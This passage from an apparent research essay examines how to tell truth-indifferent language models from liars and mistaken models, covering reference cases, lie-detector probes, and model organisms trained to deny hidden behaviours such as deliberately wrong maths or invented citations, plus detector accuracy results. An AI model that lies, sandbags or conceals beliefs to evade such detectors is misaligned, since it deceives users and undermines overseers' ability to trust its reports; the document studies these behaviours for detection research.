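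The matrix also needs many models. With 25, an observed correlation of .50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about .13 to .75, and models from the same developer are not fully independent. Even a good matrix would show only that indifference differs from the other traits in it. Campbell and Fiske note that nobody can establish that a trait is distinct from all others.

### Six reference cases

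The known groups can be six versions of the shop's chatbot. Five match the sales assistants: a sincere model, a mistaken one, an ignorant guesser, one that ignores what it knows because its training rewarded "yes" whether or not that was true, and a liar with a fixed goal, which lies only to help a sale. The sixth, the inverting liar, tells customers the opposite of what it believes.

The table lists the expected result of each test. Entries marked † have some support from a study, and the others are deductions from the definitions.

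| Case | Asked about an invented feature | Bullshit Index, sales questions | Asked plainly, then by a customer | Detail that cannot affect the sale | Internal reading during a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Does not claim to know it | 0 | Right both times | True | No false claims |
| Mistaken | Does not claim to know it | 0 | Same wrong answer | What it believes | Claim reads as true† |
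| Ignorant guesser | Claims to know it | High or undefined | "Don't know" or a guess, then "yes" | A guess | No sign of the answer† |
| Knows, rewarded regardless of truth | Claims to know it | High or undefined† | Right, then "yes" | Whatever sounds good | Claim reads as false |
| Inverting liar | Claims to know it | 0 | Right, then always wrong | False | Claim reads as false† |
| Liar with a fixed goal | Claims to know it if that helps | High or undefined | Right, then "yes" | True | Claim reads as false† |

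The support is uneven. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) provides it for the mistaken model. The paper trained models to accept false statements placed in a marked part of the prompt, and an internal measure of falsity stayed near zero for those statements. For the guesser, Al Zami and colleagues found that their knowledge direction gave honest denials lower scores than identically worded lies, but the difference was clear on only two of four models. For the two liars, the support comes from probes that detect prompted lies and denials of a hidden goal. Liang and colleagues' chatbot supports the high index in the fourth row, but it belongs there only because of how they rewarded it, since its answers would also fit the last row.

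No single test separates all six cases. The index cannot distinguish the sincere model from the mistaken one or the inverting liar. A truth probe gives the same result for the indifferent model and both liars. The plain question separates all the cases except that it cannot tell the indifferent model from the liar with a fixed goal. The test that uses a detail that cannot affect the sale should separate those two. In principle, then, these two behavioural tests are enough, and both are fairly easy to run.

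Each of these tests can fail. A lying model that suspects it is being tested can look like a mistaken model or a guesser. Adding a probe might expose it, since the mistaken model should represent its claim as true and the guesser should have no record of whether it is true. The sales test can fail because an indifferent model may happen to tell the truth about harmless details when nothing else sounds better. An experimenter would need many such details, including some where the true answer sounds dull or unlikely.

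A liar whose goal covers every subject is even harder to distinguish from an indifferent model. If a model's goal is to seem impressive on every topic, a falsehood may help it on every question, and none of the five tests would then separate the two. The problem is partly one of definition, since a liar that says "yes" to everything is both truth-indifferent and concealing. The two could still respond differently to a change of goal. If the instructions began to reward "no", a liar pursuing the goal should switch at once, while a model with a trained habit of saying "yes" might continue.

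### Whether anyone can label the cases

Known-groups validation assumes that researchers can tell which models have the trait being measured. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers mostly can't do this for deception. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers have to know the model's beliefs and goals.

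Smith and colleagues distinguish deception that depends on what the target believes from simpler deception in animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea what its owner believes. One could test this by making the owner visibly sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes tactics. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is more like the dog than the poker player.

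A second difficulty is that a model may be role-playing when it says something false. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents beneath the White House and is concealing a breach. When the President asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady gaze, as if writing a scene. MASK would count the answer as a lie, even though writing such a scene doesn't deceive anyone. When asked who had probably written such prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

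A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it kept saying so even after they asked it to stop role-playing. The same request almost always worked after the MASK prompts and when they had told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. If Gemini has accepted that it is Qwen, it is mistaken rather than lying, even though it contradicts what it says in other conversations.

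Smith and colleagues explain these difficulties by noting that beliefs, desires and actions have to be inferred together. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. A hungry dog that runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food there, because we can be fairly sure what it wants. When a chatbot tells a customer that a pair of headphones is waterproof, we may know neither its belief nor its aim. It could believe the claim and want to help, disbelieve it and want the sale, or have no aim beyond giving a trained response. A chatbot that only talks also takes no other actions that we could compare with its words, so Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

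This argument is stronger against the liar rows of the table than against the indifferent one. To show that a model's claims don't depend on what it takes to be true, a researcher needs evidence about its beliefs but doesn't need to establish its aims. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three grounds for attributing a belief: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model states it once the pressure is gone, or training required the model to absorb it. The first ground is the simplest to use in the shop example, because the experimenter can put the specification in the prompt and change it at will. The experimenter still has to establish that the model read the specification and took it seriously. Asking the model a plain question with the same specification in the prompt would help with both.

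*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently in five samples as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. It counts anything that contradicts this answer as a lie, even during role-play. Such labels are easy to apply and useful for comparing detectors, but the same rule would count an actor's lines as lies whenever they contradict the actor's own beliefs.

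### Models that may not believe what they deny

Fine-tuning a model to lie may not give researchers a known case of lying to validate a test against, because a model trained to deny knowing something may only have learned to produce the denial. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. In one of the families that hide the user's gender, the version trained to think of the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time on new tasks.

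The labels in ordinary lie datasets can be wrong too. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusals to check Llama 3.3 70B's answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects in Liars' Bench. The checking model disagreed with the answer key on 34 per cent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers or replies to ambiguous questions.

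To build better examples, they wrote instructions for seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deliberately getting maths wrong. They had two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters answer about 2,000 questions under each set of instructions, used another AI model to tidy the replies, and then trained Qwen on them with the instructions removed. One combination of model and behaviour did not lie consistently, which left 13 model organisms. Each reasons openly about its hidden behaviour but denies it in its reply.

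Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations where the written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected unrelated tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is female should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form "allée". The gender models used their belief in 60 per cent of such tasks on Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent on Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new maths questions. These rates did not need to reach 100 per cent, because in many of the tasks the belief was relevant but not necessary.

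The researchers then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Chance performance is .5.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | .85 | .52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | .81 | .65 |
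| Unrelated Questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | .85 | .50 |

A fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the model's reasoning, scored .82 on the models trained to lie. It scored well partly because the researchers had selected lies that were revealed in the model's reasoning.

The results are a reason not to validate a detector only on prompted lies, but they don't show that verified beliefs made detection harder, because the two sets of lies also differ in subject and in how the models came to tell them. When the researchers produced the gender behaviour by prompting instead of training, the Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions method still scored about .5, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored .85 on these prompted lies, which suggests that training caused its decline. Thresholds also explain some of the poor results.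 The Apollo probe's AUROC on the trained liars was .75, so it ranked the answers much better than its balanced accuracy suggests. Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results on several of the same models with a larger probe.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only validate a test on lies that some method can detect. A test might do well on all of these and still miss a model whose lies don't show in its reasoning.

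### Making an indifferent model

The same circularity would affect an indifferent reference model. If a researcher chose a model because its claims didn't vary with its beliefs, its high Bullshit Index wouldn't be evidence that the index works. The researcher would have to choose the model by some other criterion, and the best one is probably the reward used to train it.

Suppose two copies of a model learn to answer customers from a product table. The first gets the same reward for "yes" on every kind of question, whether or not the product has the feature. The second gets a reward for "yes" on features that affect the sale and for accuracy on all other details. The first copy corresponds to the indifferent model and the second to the liar with a fixed goal. A third copy could get rewards for accuracy but receive a false table, which would make it mistaken, and a fourth could receive no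 table.

The reward would still not guarantee the result. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, and the first copy might learn to ignore the table or stop being able to read it. The researcher could ask it plain questions to check that it still knows the table's contents, and then use it to validate the index, the probe and the other tests. The researcher should not use the reference models to validate any test that helped select them.

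The false table could also fail if the model recognised it as false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* suggests that training can help. Its original model accepted only 9 per cent of new false facts, but accepted 65 per cent after training on 100 false facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The problem should be smaller for a shop, because the false entries can be plausible.

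### Models that track the truth only in some subjects

A model may fit one row of the table when doing mathematics and another when selling headphones. Its behaviour can even vary within a subject. Cooney and colleagues' maths models answer normally in languages other than English, so testing them in French would not reveal anything wrong.

A single score can hide this completely. One simple measure of how far claims follow beliefs is

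D = P(asserts | believes true) − P(asserts | believes false)

which is 1 for a sincere speaker and 0 for one whose claims don't depend on belief. Suppose a model asserts 95 per cent of the mathematical statements it believes and 5 per cent of those it disbelieves, but says "yes" to every question about products. D is .90 in mathematics and 0 in the shop. With equal numbers of questions, half of them believed, the overall figure is .45. The Bullshit Index, which is undefined in the shop, comes to about .48 for the two subjects together. A model that was moderately careless in both subjects could get exactly the same scores. Making nine questions in ten mathematical would also raise the first model's D to .81, with no change in its conduct.

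Psychologists have a version of the matrix for this situation. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) used data from 18,047 students to measure five traits, including interest and confidence, in each of five school subjects. They treat the school subject as worth studying in its own right instead of as a source of error. A matrix for language models could have rows for indifference, concealment and ignorance, each measured separately for medicine, shopping, politics and the model's own behaviour. If indifference in one subject barely correlated with indifference in another, a model's general indifference score would mean little.

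Scoring each subject separately requires more questions. With 25 believed and 25 disbelieved statements in a subject, the 95 per cent margin of error on D can be as large as ±.28. With 200 of each, the maximum falls to about ±.10.
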